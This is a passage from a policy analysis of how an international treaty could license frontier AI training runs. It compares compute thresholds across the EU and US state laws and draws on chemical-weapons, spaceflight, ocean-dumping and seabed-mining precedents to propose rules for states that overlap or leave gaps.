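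The matching American figures may not stay the same either. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions, taking account of international and federal thresholds, but the legislature decides. Agencies in New York and Illinois will make their own recommendations from 2028 and 2029. The European Commission can amend the EU's thresholds itself. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a guide to putting California's law into practice, still lists which companies such rules should cover among the choices California has to make.

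### How many models fall between the thresholds

CSIS used data from the research organization Epoch AI to count the models above each threshold in May 2026. About eighteen had been trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, the level above which the EU presumes systemic risk. Three of them, xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5, also exceeded the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

The real numbers are almost certainly higher. All three listed models above 10^26 FLOP came out in 2025, and none is from Anthropic or Google. Leading developers now seldom publish their training compute, so outsiders have to estimate it and sometimes lack the information to do so. If David Sacks is right that leading models take about 10^27 FLOP to train, every company at the frontier has probably passed 10^26. CSIS infers that California's revenue and compute tests together would cover only xAI and OpenAI. But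 a developer knows how much compute it used, and its duties depend on that amount whether or not Epoch AI knows it.

Governments can also disagree about how many models meet a threshold. While South Korea's decree was still a draft, Asia Business Daily reported that no domestic or foreign model met its standard of 10^26 FLOP. In October 2025 the Carnegie Endowment cited outside analysts who thought a few models already did. The ministry may have relied on published figures, or it may have been considering its additional criteria as well. A licensing authority would have to settle the question, because a developer needs to know before it starts training whether it must apply.

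Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* also finds only a handful of models above 10^26 FLOP so far. It cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Kumar and Manning's 2025 forecast gives 90% confidence intervals of 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP and 45 to 148 above 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028.

In May 2026 the 10^25 threshold covered about six times as many known models as the 10^26 threshold. Under these forecasts, it would cover only about twice as many by the end of 2028, because the number of models above 10^26 would grow faster. The number of models between the two thresholds would still grow, from about fifteen to perhaps a hundred, so a treaty that used the lower threshold would need a much larger licensing authority than one that used the higher threshold. Kumar and Manning also considered a moving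 threshold, set at a tenth of the largest training run so far, and expected it to cover only about 14 to 16 new models a year.

The present difference in thresholds has a limited effect on the models in between. Their developers must assess and reduce systemic risks if they offer the models in Europe, but they have no duties under the compute triggers of the other four laws, and none of them has to stop training while an official decides.

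Developers may also be tempted to stay just below a threshold. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* reports this worry about the 10^26 figure. A developer planning a training run of 1.05×10^26 FLOP could cut it by 5% and probably lose little performance. To stay below the EU's threshold, it would have to cut the run by more than 90%. A frontier developer that disliked the European rules would therefore be more likely to keep the model out of Europe than to shrink it.

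### Meeting the strictest rule

CSIS compared nine laws, bills, codes and proposals, including the EU's code of practice and the safety commitments that AI companies made in Seoul in 2024. It found more agreement on what developers must do than on which models the duties cover. All nine call for developers to write a safety framework, publish at least part of it, assess a model's risks and take measures against them.

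The rules differ in the size of the models they cover, which companies in the supply chain have duties, and what harm counts. The three American laws define a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The EU's definition of a serious incident includes a single death. The EU's code also covers risks to society, such as large-scale manipulation, which the American laws leave out.

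A developer can deal with many of these differences by following the strictest version of each duty everywhere. The clearest example is incident reporting, for which California generally allows 15 days, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. All three require a report within 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The EU's code allows two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, and longer for other harm. A developer that reported every incident within two days, and within 24 hours for those imminent risks, would meet all of these deadlines.

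The same approach works for safety frameworks. New York requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it handles a list of risks. California also requires a description, but its law doesn't say "in detail", so a document written for New York should satisfy California. Illinois adds a yearly independent audit, which costs more, but a company can show the same audit report to everyone. According to Brookings, companies are unlikely to vary their safety practices between American states, which means that California's law in effect sets a national standard.

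Legislators have made it easier to comply with several laws by counting compliance with one toward another. California and New York can let developers meet their incident-reporting rules by following an equivalent federal rule. An earlier version of Illinois's law extended this to the whole act, provided that the federal rule also required independent audits. A separate Illinois bill would have accepted a developer's agreement to follow the safety requirements adopted under Article 56 of the EU's AI Act, which covers codes of practice. South Korea's government planned to recognize similar duties that companies had already fulfilled under other laws, according to Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Enforcement Decree Focuses on Flexibility and Promotion*.

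Licenses are harder to share between states than reports. A developer can choose to write a more thorough report than the law requires, but it needs a state to grant it a license. A license from a state with a strict law does not give the developer permission in a second state with a weaker law. The developer may also be unable to get a license early as a precaution, because an authority may have no power to consider a model below its threshold. If a state refuses a license, the developer cannot overcome the refusal by writing a better report for another state.

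Waiting is also expensive. A developer that has reserved 30,000 H100s at $2 an hour each pays about $130 million over 90 days, even if it cannot use them yet. It could apply before reserving the chips, but it would still lose the time. If it only has to file a report at release, it can do most of the work during training. A difference in thresholds therefore matters much more to developers when the thresholds determine who has to wait than when they only trigger a report.

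New York already has a rule somewhat like a license. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a current disclosure statement and paid its share of the supervising office's costs. The statement covers the developer's owners, addresses and contacts, and the developer must renew it every two years. This is registration rather than licensing, because the developer does not have to wait for the office to approve the model. The civil penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1% of the revenue threshold for a large developer. An earlier version of the Illinois law contained a similar rule. A company can easily file in two states, but it would face more difficulty if each state's office could refuse approval.

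### Chemical mixtures

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in April 1997, requires members to declare industrial plants that handle more than set amounts of certain chemicals. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) can visit the larger plants. The convention sorts the chemicals into schedules by their danger and ordinary uses. Part A of Schedule 2 lists three toxic chemicals, and Part B lists ingredients for making chemical weapons. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry makes in large quantities.

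Industry often handles these chemicals in mixtures, so the drafters had to decide how concentrated a mixture must be before the convention covers it. They did not agree on a number. The convention exempts low-concentration mixtures unless the total weight of the chemical and the ease of recovering it pose a risk, and it left the members to adopt guidelines on what counts as a low concentration.

Until they did, states applied their own limits. Perfluoroisobutene (PFIB), a very poisonous gas in Part A of Schedule 2, was an awkward case because it forms as a by-product of making materials like Teflon. Suppose two identical plants each produce two tonnes of PFIB a year in a waste stream that is 5% PFIB. A state with a 1% limit would declare its plant but a state with a 30% limit would not, so only the first plant would face routine inspections, even though both are equally dangerous.

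Members settled the easier part in May 2000. They agreed that states need not declare mixtures with 30% or less of a chemical from Part B of Schedule 2 or from Schedule 3. They could not agree on the three toxic chemicals in Part A until December 2009, and the solution they found has three bands:

| Share of a Part A chemical in the mixture | When a state must declare the plant |
|---|---|
| 1% or less | Never on account of the mixture |
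| More than 1%, up to 10% | If the yearly amount reaches the higher weight used for inspections |
| More than 10% | If the yearly amount exceeds the ordinary weight for declarations |

For PFIB, the ordinary threshold is 100 kilograms a year and the higher one is a tonne. Both plants in the example now need a declaration, since each produces two tonnes in a 5% mixture. If each produced only 500 kilograms, neither would need a declaration at 5%, but both would at 20%.

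Each member had to put the guidelines into its own law or regulations, and some were slow to do it. Years after the 2009 decision, the OPCW was still urging the remaining members to adopt the limits. An AI treaty with a common threshold would need a deadline for national laws and someone to check them. Otherwise, countries could keep applying different thresholds despite the treaty.

The different limits caused some harm, but not much. Companies in strict states had more paperwork and inspections than their competitors, and the OPCW could not easily compare countries' declarations. If an exporting state and an importing state used different limits, their records of the same shipment might not match. But the ban on chemical weapons applied in every member state. No member could lawfully make a weapon from PFIB, at any concentration, and the OPCW could still inspect an undeclared plant if another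 member demanded it.

In 2000 the members also decided which mixtures containing Schedule 2 chemicals could still go to non-parties, despite the convention's ban on supplying them with those chemicals. For the Part A chemicals they set a limit of 1%, nine years before they settled the limits for declaring them. They probably had more reason to hurry, because different export limits, unlike different declaration limits, would have let a buyer refused by one member turn to another.

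Their banded rule could also improve the revenue test for AI developers. In the American laws, most duties require both large compute and large revenue, so a laboratory without sales is exempt from them however large its model is. A treaty could instead require a license for every training run above 10^26 FLOP, and for runs between 10^25 and 10^26 only if the developer is large. Small companies training models in the lower band would then need no license, but a company at the frontier would need one even if it had no sales.

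### When a difference defeats the treaty

Some differences between licensing thresholds would do no harm. In the four-state example, D requires a license to sell a model trained with 5×10^25 FLOP, while A, B and C do not. D's rule protects people in D and does not affect the other three states. The developer must file one more application, and it may decide not to sell in D if the market is small. D's residents bear most of that burden, and D's government can weigh it against the protection.

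Training is different, because a developer can move it and the finished model can affect people anywhere. Suppose state C requires a license for training runs above 10^26 FLOP, and state B only for runs above 10^27. A developer planning a run of 5×10^26 FLOP can avoid C's review by renting chips in B. C then loses control over the model and income from the data center, so it has a reason to raise its threshold. B's officials may have chosen 10^27 because they considered 10^26 too low, not because they wanted to compete with C.

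Whether B's higher threshold matters depends on who else may license the run. If several states have that power and each counts the whole run, a run of C operations needs at least one license when

C > min(T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ),

where C is now the size of the run and each T is one state's threshold. The lowest threshold decides. If the developer's home state, A, also licenses its companies' training abroad, with a threshold of 10^26, the developer gains nothing by going to B.

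If the treaty gives one state the exclusive right to license training, only that state's threshold counts. The danger that a developer will avoid licensing is greatest if the right belongs to the state where training takes place, because the developer chooses that state each time it rents chips. Moving its headquarters or parent company is slower and easier to notice, but a home state with a high threshold could exempt its own companies wherever they trained.

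When a developer publishes a model's weights, the most permissive state in effect sets the rules for everyone, because people anywhere can download them. A company that keeps its most capable model for internal use can likewise run it in whichever state requires the least.

A treaty can therefore let each state choose its own threshold for sales on its own market, but training, internal use and the publication of weights need an agreed maximum threshold and common rules for counting compute. The EU could keep its threshold of 10^25 and the United States its 10^26 if the agreed maximum were 10^26. If it were 10^25, the United States would have to license the fifteen or so models that its states' laws do not now cover.

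## When two states both require a license

An agreed maximum threshold would ensure that at least one state licensed a large training run. It would not stop three or four states from doing so, since international law lets every state with a genuine connection to an activity regulate it. The extra licenses may be a nuisance for the developer or may make the training run impossible.

### Overlap and conflict

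In the mildest case, the developer can get both licenses. State A, its home state, might want a plan for protecting the model's weights from theft, while state B, where the computers are, wants an estimate of the training compute. The developer writes both documents, waits for both licenses, and then starts training.

Conditions conflict when the developer cannot meet both. Suppose B forbids the developer to move the weights out of the data center until B has accepted the safety tests, and A requires a copy in its own laboratory before training ends. Each demand is sensible, but one government has to change its terms, for example by letting A's testers work at the data center in B.

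One state may also permit what another forbids. If state A licenses a developer to train a model in state B and B refuses a license, A's license does not override B's refusal. The developer can still obey both states by not training in B, because a license allows an activity without requiring it. Obeying both is impossible only if one state orders what the other prohibits, as when France ordered Dresser France in 1982 to deliver equipment despite a United States ban. B's refusal can still cause a dispute between the governments, especially if A wanted the model for its own hospitals or army.

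### What a second license costs and what it adds

Delay is the easiest cost to calculate. A 90-day review costs a developer with 30,000 reserved H100s $130 million. A second 90-day review adds nothing to that if both run at the same time, but the total rises to about $260 million if the second authority waits for the first to finish.

Every application also exposes secrets. An authority that licenses training will want to see the code and the training data, and perhaps copies of the model to test. A second authority gives thieves another set of computers to attack and another group of officials to bribe. Developers may also fear that a foreign government will pass their methods to a local competitor.

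Responsibility can also become unclear. If A and B each assume that the other has checked the data center's security, neither will check it, and each can blame the other after a theft.

A second authority may notice a danger that the first one missed. If each authority wrongly approves 20% of dangerous training runs, and their mistakes are independent, both approve only 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%, of these runs. But a second authority also increases the number of safe runs that are blocked. If each wrongly refuses 10% of safe runs, again independently, the two together block 1 − 0.9², or 19%.

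In practice the two authorities' mistakes would not be independent, because both would read the same documents and run similar tests. If B just copied A's conclusion, the developer would have to file twice without making anyone safer. A second license is most useful when the second authority examines something different or has less reason to favor the developer.

### Two "appropriate" states for one rocket

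Governments have dealt with double licensing in commercial spaceflight for decades. Article VI of the 1967 *Outer Space Treaty* (NTI) requires private activities in space to have "authorization and continuing supervision by the appropriate State Party". The treaty does not define "appropriate", which could mean the state with the launch site, the company's home state, or both.

According to *Authorization of Space Activities*, by Aoki, Jah and Hobe, most states' laws cover both space activities carried out from their territory and those their nationals carry out elsewhere, though some cover only one of the two. A company that launches from a foreign country can therefore easily need two licenses.

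Under the U.S. Code's *Restrictions on launches, operations, and reentries*, the United States requires a license for any launch from its territory, and for launches anywhere by American citizens and companies organized under American law. The requirement is narrower for a foreign company that Americans control, which the U.S. Code's *Definitions* also treat as a US citizen. Such a company needs an American license to launch from a foreign country only if that country has agreed that the United States has jurisdiction. It needs one to launch from the high seas unless an agreement gives jurisdiction to a foreign government. American law thus gives priority to the state with the launch site, but only for foreign companies that Americans control.

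New Zealand's *Outer Space and High-altitude Activities Act 2017* has no such exception. Anyone who launches from New Zealand needs a launch license, and a New Zealand national who launches from another country needs an overseas launch license. Any company incorporated in New Zealand counts as a national, whoever owns it.

Governments insist on their own licenses partly because they may have to pay for accidents. MBIE's *International regulatory cooperation on space activities*, a case study by New Zealand's business ministry, explains that a launching state is absolutely liable for damage its space objects cause on the ground. More than one state can be a launching state for the same rocket, and a victim's government may claim compensation from any of them, so none can safely assume that another has checked the launch. States have no comparable treaty liability for AI models, so an AI authority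 would risk less by relying on a careless partner.

### How the two governments license Rocket Lab

Rocket Lab, an American company with a New Zealand subsidiary, launches its Electron rockets from New Zealand's Mahia Peninsula. It needs approval from both New Zealand and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses commercial launches. New Zealand had no space law when the company arrived, so the government signed a contract with Rocket Lab in September 2016 as a temporary substitute, and the company operated under that contract and its FAA licenses. In March 2019, New Zealand granted the first licenses under its 2017 space law, one for the launches and one for the launch site, according to the New Zealand Law Society's *NZ Space Agency grants launch and facility licences*.

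New Zealand had few people who could judge whether a rocket was safe, so its act lets the minister treat a foreign license as meeting some or all of the criteria for a New Zealand one. MBIE accepts the FAA's licenses as proof that Rocket Lab's launches are safe and that the company is technically capable. Before accepting a foreign license, officials examine how the foreign authority makes decisions, trains its staff and audits its own work.

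The result is a division of labor, although both states issue a license.

| Question | Who examines it |
|---|---|
| Safety of the flight and skill of the company | The FAA, whose findings New Zealand accepts |
| Size of a possible loss, for insurance | The FAA calculates it, and New Zealand sets its own insurance condition |
| Safety on the ground before launch | Mainly New Zealand |
| New Zealand's security and national interest | New Zealand |
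| What the rocket carries | Both, and New Zealand issues its own permit |
| Access to American rocket technology | The United States |

New Zealand's minister can refuse a launch that the FAA considers safe if not satisfied that it is in the national interest. The minister must also consult colleagues responsible for the intelligence agencies, and cannot grant the license if the prime minister certifies a significant risk to national security. A payload, such as a satellite, needs a separate permit even when it is harmless. MBIE's *Permitting Decision Summary* describes a one-meter aluminum structure that went through the permit process despite having no engine, radio or hazardous materials.

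This second check covers questions the FAA cannot answer for New Zealand, but outsiders have little evidence of how strict it is. Rocket Lab has carried payloads for American military and intelligence agencies, which some New Zealanders oppose. The Gisborne Herald reported that every payload New Zealand had already permitted would still be accepted under a newer policy. The earlier decisions may have been careful, or both policies may be lenient.

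The two procedures can also run at the same time. The preparatory stage of an FAA application often takes more than a year, and the FAA then has 180 days to decide once it accepts the application as complete enough. New Zealand's minister does not have to wait for that decision and can rely on a foreign license that is likely to be granted, but the New Zealand license then takes effect only after the foreign one is granted. If the FAA later changes or revokes its license, Rocket Lab must tell the minister, who may suspend or revoke the New Zealand license if the change affects safety, security or other national interests.

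The FAA's *Memorandum of Cooperation on International Commercial Space Transportation*, which replaced a 2018 version in 2024, sets out what the FAA and New Zealand's MBIE tell each other. The FAA intends to report accidents, changes to licenses and any significant waiver of its rules, with the reasons, and to let New Zealand officials observe its inspections in New Zealand. MBIE considers this exchange necessary because a state that recognizes foreign licenses may otherwise miss changes in the system it relies on. But the memorandum is not binding, and either side can end it, usually with 60 days' notice.

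An annex to the memorandum also shows that a foreign license may cover less abroad than it does at home. The FAA's license covers hazardous preparations at the site for launches from American soil, but for launches from other countries, a "launch" begins only at ignition or the first movement that starts the flight, and the main American rules on ground safety don't apply. If New Zealand had assumed that an FAA license always covers the same things, the fueling of a rocket at Mahia might have gone unlicensed. A state that accepts foreign AI licenses should likewise check what they cover outside the country that issued them. For instance, a license might not cover the physical security of a foreign data center.

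### Protecting secrets from a second regulator

Rockets use much of the same technology as ballistic missiles, so the United States did not want a second government to learn how Electron works. Under a 2016 treaty, published as MBIE's *Technology Safeguards Agreement*, only people authorized by the United States may control access to the rockets and the areas set aside for them. In return, the United States must tell New Zealand in writing what each American spacecraft does, in enough detail for New Zealand to decide whether the launch would be lawful. This lets New Zealand judge a satellite's purpose without seeing its design.

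Under the treaty, New Zealand may not allow the launch of a spacecraft from a third country if either government finds the launch contrary to its laws, regulations or policies. The two states have therefore agreed in advance that a launch cannot go ahead if one permits it and the other forbids it.

New Zealand's police and safety inspectors still need to enter the site. Under MBIE's *TSA side arrangement*, Americans are normally present when they enter, and officials photograph or seize equipment only as far as an investigation requires. Where possible, the workplace safety agency gets a report on whether the equipment is safe instead of information about the technology.

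An AI treaty could reduce duplicate disclosure in similar ways. B's inspectors could read the training code on a computer inside the data center without taking a copy. A could send B its test results and methods but keep the weights. B would have to rely on A's tests more than if it ran its own, so the second check would lose some of its benefit.

The Rocket Lab system kept working after a launch failed in May 2021. Both licenses remained in force during the investigation, and New Zealand's regulator stayed in constant contact with the FAA, Hawkes Bay Today reported. But MBIE points out that American agencies wanted Rocket Lab to succeed and wanted New Zealand's rules to resemble their own. Two states whose AI companies competed with each other would find this cooperation harder.

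### The permit for dumping at sea

The United States and New Zealand were able to keep two licenses because they coordinated. The treaties on dumping waste at sea, the London Convention of 1972 and its 1996 Protocol, go further and name one state to issue the permit. The Protocol replaces the convention among states that have joined both.

A ship may fly one state's flag, load waste in another state and dump it on the high seas. Article VI of the convention (reproduced in the Admiralty & Maritime Law Guide) and Article 9.2 of the protocol (in NOAA's *London Dumping Protocol*) have essentially the same rule for which state issues the permit. If the ship loads the waste in a member state, that state issues the permit. The flag state issues it only if the ship loads the waste in a non-member state.

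If a Dutch ship loads waste in a British port, for example, only Britain issues the permit. If the same ship loads in a country outside the treaty, the Netherlands has to issue it. Giving the loading state priority makes sense because its officials can test the waste and stop the ship before it leaves. If no treaty member controls the port, the flag state can at least punish the shipowner, even if it is far away.

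The United States put the rule into practice in the U.S. Code's *Dumping permit program*, which requires a US-flagged ship to have an American permit to carry waste from a foreign port for dumping. If the port is in another member state, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must treat that state's permit as its own, provided the permit complies with the convention and is one the EPA could have issued itself. The EPA cannot issue permits for high-level radioactive waste, so a US-flagged ship could not rely on a foreign permit to dump it.

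A ship may still need another state's approval even when the loading state has priority. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, nobody may dump waste in a coastal state's territorial sea or exclusive economic zone, or onto its continental shelf, without that state's express approval. A ship that loads waste in Britain and dumps it off Ireland therefore needs Britain's approval to take the waste out for dumping and Ireland's approval to dump it in Irish waters.

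The rule appears to have caused little friction between governments, but few difficult cases have arisen. Most permits are for sediment that ports dredge from their harbors, and ships usually dump it off the coast of the same country. The record is also incomplete, because many members do not submit the yearly permit reports that the treaties require.

A 2012 incident shows why it helps to have a clear rule for which state is responsible. A Canadian company spread about 100 tonnes of iron sulfate in the Pacific, without a permit, to make plankton grow. Because the ship had sailed from Canada, the priority rule made Canada responsible, and no other government had to work out whether the case was its own. Canadian officials searched the company's offices the following year, although having the rule in place had not ensured that the company would apply for a permit.

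The rule fitted less well when countries began planning to store carbon dioxide under the seabed. The gas may be captured in one state and injected beneath the waters of another, so the state of loading is not the one that knows the storage site. In 2009 the protocol's members adopted an amendment to allow exports for this purpose, provided the exporting and receiving states have an agreement or arrangement that allocates responsibility for permits. Arrangements with non-parties must also contain provisions at least equivalent to the protocol's, including those on permits (Tractatenblad, 2011). Too few members ratified the amendment for it to take effect quickly, so in 2019 the members agreed that states could apply it provisionally. Denmark and Belgium made the first such arrangement in 2022.

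### A priority rule for the four-state example

No published draft of an AI treaty appears to contain a priority rule like the one for dumping, so the analysis below is original. It starts from the dumping rule.

Without a priority rule, four states may each require a training license: the developer's home state A, the training states B and C, and even D, where the developer only sells access. If each state counts the whole run of 1.1×10^26 FLOP, the run exceeds every state's threshold, and the developer needs four training licenses. A and D may each require another license before release.

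If the data center takes the place of the port, and the developer's home state that of the flag state, the rule becomes:

*The member state where training takes place issues the training license, and other members accept it as their own. If training takes place in a non-party, the developer's home state issues the license.*

Suppose first that the developer trains the whole model in B. B issues the only training license, and A and D accept it. D can still require a license for the sale, as a coastal state decides about its own waters. A can keep its license for release, and D can accept A's test results but still make its own decision about its market. Giving B priority over training avoids duplicate reviews of the same run and leaves D in control of sales.

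If B has less expertise than A, as New Zealand had less than the United States, it could ask A for a technical assessment. B, which can switch off the chips, would still make the decision, but the developer would go through only one detailed review, by the authority that knows it best.

A might still worry that B will approve anything. A could copy the American dumping law and accept only a license that its own authority could have issued. But if A examined every application in detail to check this, applicants would in effect need two licenses again. A deadline would limit that review by requiring A to object within, say, 30 days of receiving the application or else accept B's decision.

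The American law also offers a better way to draft the home state's role, because it keeps the duty to obtain an American permit in force until another member has issued an acceptable one. An AI treaty should likewise end A's requirement only when another member has issued a license for the whole run. If the treaty instead canceled A's requirement whenever training took place in a member state, a run split between B and C could go unlicensed. B and C might each count only the computation on their own soil and not require a license, and A could no longer step in.

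### Two training states

Under the dumping rule, a model trained in both B and C would need a license from each. If a ship loads 6,000 tonnes of waste in B and 5,000 in C, each state can issue a permit for its own share, because each can test the waste in its own port. A training run can't be divided this way, so B and C would both review the same model, and their conditions might conflict. The treaty needs a further rule, and there are at least three candidates.

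**The home state decides.** A, the home state, knows the developer and can review the whole run. But a developer that expected B to refuse a license could rent a few chips in C, so that the run spans two states and the decision moves to A.

**Both training states decide together.** The developer submits one application, and B and C must agree on the answer, much as the seabed mining rules sometimes require two states to sponsor one company. This keeps a second check and prevents conflicting conditions. It may also be slow, and if there were five training states, any one of them could delay the run.

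**The state with the largest share leads.** In the example, B would lead with 6×10^25 of the 1.1×10^26 FLOP, or about 55%. Renting a few chips in C would not change that. The plan in the application should determine which state leads, because measurements during training are too uncertain. If the calculation used 40% utilization for B but the true figure were 30%, B's total would be 4.5×10^25 FLOP, less than C's.

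A lead state seems the best of the three options, but C should still receive the whole file and be able to object by a fixed date. The shares are so close that the developer could make C the lead state by moving just over 5×10^24 FLOP, less than 5% of the run, and it would naturally choose the more lenient authority. An objection would have to suspend the entire application. If C could refuse only its own part, the developer could move that part to B and train the same model there. The treaty's technical body could then settle the objection within, for example, 60 days.

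Comparing shares is harder when some of the computation takes place in a non-party. If the 6×10^25 FLOP were performed in a non-party instead of B, a simple solution would be to credit them to A, which stands in for the non-party, and A would then lead. A could not inspect the foreign data center, so it would have to rely on the developer's records and on its power to punish the developer for false ones.

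| Where training takes place | Who licenses it under the dumping rule | Who licenses it with a lead state |
|---|---|---|
| All in B | B | B |
| 6×10^25 FLOP in B, 5×10^25 in C | B and C | B, unless C objects |
| All in a non-party | A | A |
| 6×10^25 FLOP in a non-party, 5×10^25 in C | A and C | A, unless C objects |

All four rows assume that A is a treaty member. If neither the developer's home state nor any state where it trains is a member, a priority rule cannot assign the license to any state.

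## When no treaty state requires a license

Suppose A and B never join the treaty and the developer trains its whole model in B. C then has no connection to the training run, and D can regulate only the sale. The developer needs no approval for the training unless A or B has its own licensing law.

Gaps can also arise among members. An agreed maximum threshold would stop a member from setting its own threshold too high, but the member could weaken its law in other ways, such as by counting only the computation done on its own soil. A developer can also avoid a strict state's license requirement by renting chips in a non-party state for its next model, or by moving its parent company there.

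Governments have faced similar problems with deep seabed mining, where a mining group that holds contracts under a treaty has applied to a state outside that treaty for permission to mine.

### Sponsorship of seabed mining

Parts of the ocean floor beyond national waters are covered with potato-sized nodules that contain nickel, cobalt, copper and manganese. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea allows a company to explore for or mine them only under a contract with the International Seabed Authority, to which all the convention's members belong. To get a contract, the company needs a member state to sponsor it and commit to making it follow the rules, so sponsorship works much like a license.

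The main guide to these rules is *Responsibilities and Obligations of States with Respect to Activities in the Area* (2011), an advisory opinion from the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea. A company needs sponsorship from its state of nationality. If another state or its nationals effectively control the company, it needs that state's sponsorship too. No state has a duty to sponsor anyone, so either state can stop the project by declining.

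Nauru had prompted the request for the opinion because it feared liability it could not afford. The Chamber held that a sponsor is liable only if it failed to take proper care and that failure caused damage. But it refused to give poorer states lighter general duties, because companies from rich countries could then set up subsidiaries in poor ones to escape strict controls. It warned that the spread of sponsoring states "of convenience" would endanger uniform protection of the sea. An AI treaty could likewise hold every licensing state to one minimum standard and help the poorer ones pay for experts.

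The requirement of a second sponsor has been weaker in practice than on paper. Nauru sponsors Nauru Ocean Resources Inc. (NORI), which signed its exploration contract in July 2011 (International Seabed Authority, 2026), and Tonga sponsors Tonga Offshore Mining Limited (TOML). Both companies are subsidiaries of The Metals Company, which is based in Vancouver, but Canada sponsors neither. The convention does not define effective control, and the Authority accepted Nauru and Tonga as sole sponsors. A treaty that required licenses from two states would have to define control, for example as the power to appoint most of a developer's directors, and settle how the two states share liability. For seabed mining, the Chamber held that multiple sponsors are jointly and severally liable unless the Authority's regulations provide otherwise, so a claimant could seek the full amount from any one of them.

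### The Metals Company's American application

The United States has never ratified the convention. Its own law, the Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act of 1980, lets the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) license American citizens and companies to explore and mine in international waters. The Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026) explains that Congress meant the act to apply only until a treaty regulated the industry. The convention took effect in 1994, but the act is still in force.

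In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up such permits, and The Metals Company applied within days through its American subsidiary. The Canadian group had become eligible simply by incorporating that subsidiary in the United States. Its application covers many of the same areas as its contracts with the Authority, according to Mongabay's *UN regulator delays deep sea mining rules but extends criticized exploration* (2026).

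The application was still pending in November 2026. The company had filed a new version in March, combining an exploration license with a permit for commercial mining. In August, NOAA's *Deep Seabed Mining* (2026) announced that the application contained all the required information and set a public hearing for 13 October. WorkBoat points out that this finding is not an approval. Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026) reported that on 9 November the company said it expected a decision by mid-December. Its shares rose 13% that morning, so investors evidently value a permit even from a state that is not party to the treaty.

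NOAA had also certified an exploration application from the company, apparently for a second area. Two conservation groups sued on 30 September, arguing that the agency had not let the public see the relevant documents. Other companies have followed The Metals Company. *NOAA Advances Deep Sea Minerals Application in Latest U.S. Seabed Mining Move* (Schuler, 2026) reported in June that Deep Sea Minerals Corp. had passed an early stage under the same law.

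Treaty members have objected, with little effect so far. In July 2025 the Authority opened an inquiry into whether the group was still honoring its contracts, which Energy Daily noted it could lose. In June 2026 NORI and TOML challenged the inquiry as unfair before the Seabed Disputes Chamber, which ruled on 18 July. Nauru's government called the ruling a unanimous decision in NORI's favor, according to PINA, a Pacific news agency. Greenpeace International, which campaigns against the mining, says the judges only told the Authority to keep the inquiry separate from its decision on extending NORI's contract. On 20 July the Authority's Council extended that contract by five years.

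Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026) records that, at the same session, members unanimously supported the convention, reaffirmed the Authority's exclusive mandate and discussed asking the Chamber for an opinion on activities outside it. By 1 August, Greenpeace International counted 46 countries in favor of a moratorium. The inquiry continues. More than a year after the application, members agreed on the principle but had not penalized the company for applying elsewhere. Their main sanction, canceling contracts, would also hurt Nauru and Tonga, and it matters less to a company that can mine the same area with an American permit.

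An AI treaty could provide a stronger sanction by requiring every member state to suspend a developer's licenses if an affiliate trained a model without a license in a non-member state. Members would have to write that rule in advance, because some will have an interest in leniency once a case arises.

An AI treaty might face a more serious gap than the seabed treaty does. The Metals Company still needs a license to mine, whereas the United States requires none for training a model. Members of the seabed treaty can also argue that the United States has no right to open the seabed to mining because it belongs to no state, although this is disputed. Members of an AI treaty could not make that argument about a data center in Texas, which is on US territory.

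### Whether AI developers would move

In *AI regulation*, Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold model the choice as a game between governments and companies. When a government regulates an activity on its territory, a company can comply, withdraw from the market, or move the activity abroad and keep selling to the same customers. Google, for example, scanned books in the United States, where copyright law allowed it, and offered the resulting search service in Europe. If a company moves the activity, the government can either tolerate the move or extend its law to conduct abroad.

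Lancieri and colleagues consider such moves relatively rare, partly because companies expect governments to respond. Moving is expensive for a business that depends on large physical assets and cheap for one that sells digital goods. Frontier AI combines the two, since a finished model can be sent abroad in minutes but the data center that trained it cannot be moved that quickly.

If leading models now take about 10^27 FLOP, as David Sacks said, training one in 100 days at 40% utilization takes about 290,000 H100s. These chips would cost around $9 billion at 2025 prices and draw 290 megawatts. Leaving them idle during a 90-day review would cost about $1.25 billion in rent, which is a real reason to train elsewhere. But building a new site abroad would take longer than the review. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) puts the fastest construction of a frontier data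 center so far at around four months, and the fastest planned for a site of about a gigawatt at twelve months.

A developer could avoid that delay by renting chips already running in a country outside the treaty, though few countries other than the United States and China could offer so many. If a state refuses a license altogether, the developer is comparing the cost of moving with the loss of the whole model. A treaty that bans some training therefore creates much more pressure to relocate than one that only delays it.

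Staff and customers also make it harder for developers to leave treaty states. A company that moved its headquarters would have to persuade its researchers to follow and get them visas. It would lose its sales in treaty states too, but only if those states refused to admit unlicensed models.

AI companies' reported moves abroad in 2025 and 2026 were mostly made to get chips and capital. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance were training models in Southeast Asian data centers to use Nvidia chips they could not buy at home. Manus, a startup that makes AI agents, moved its headquarters from China to Singapore that year. When Meta agreed to buy it, China's Commerce Ministry said it would examine whether the deal complied with Chinese export and investment rules, so China still claimed authority despite the move.

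No frontier developer appears to have moved abroad to avoid a safety law. That is weak evidence about licensing, because no Western safety law requires a developer to get permission before training a model. The Chinese cases suggest that companies move training abroad when a domestic or foreign rule cuts them off from something they badly need, but that their managers and researchers mostly stay.

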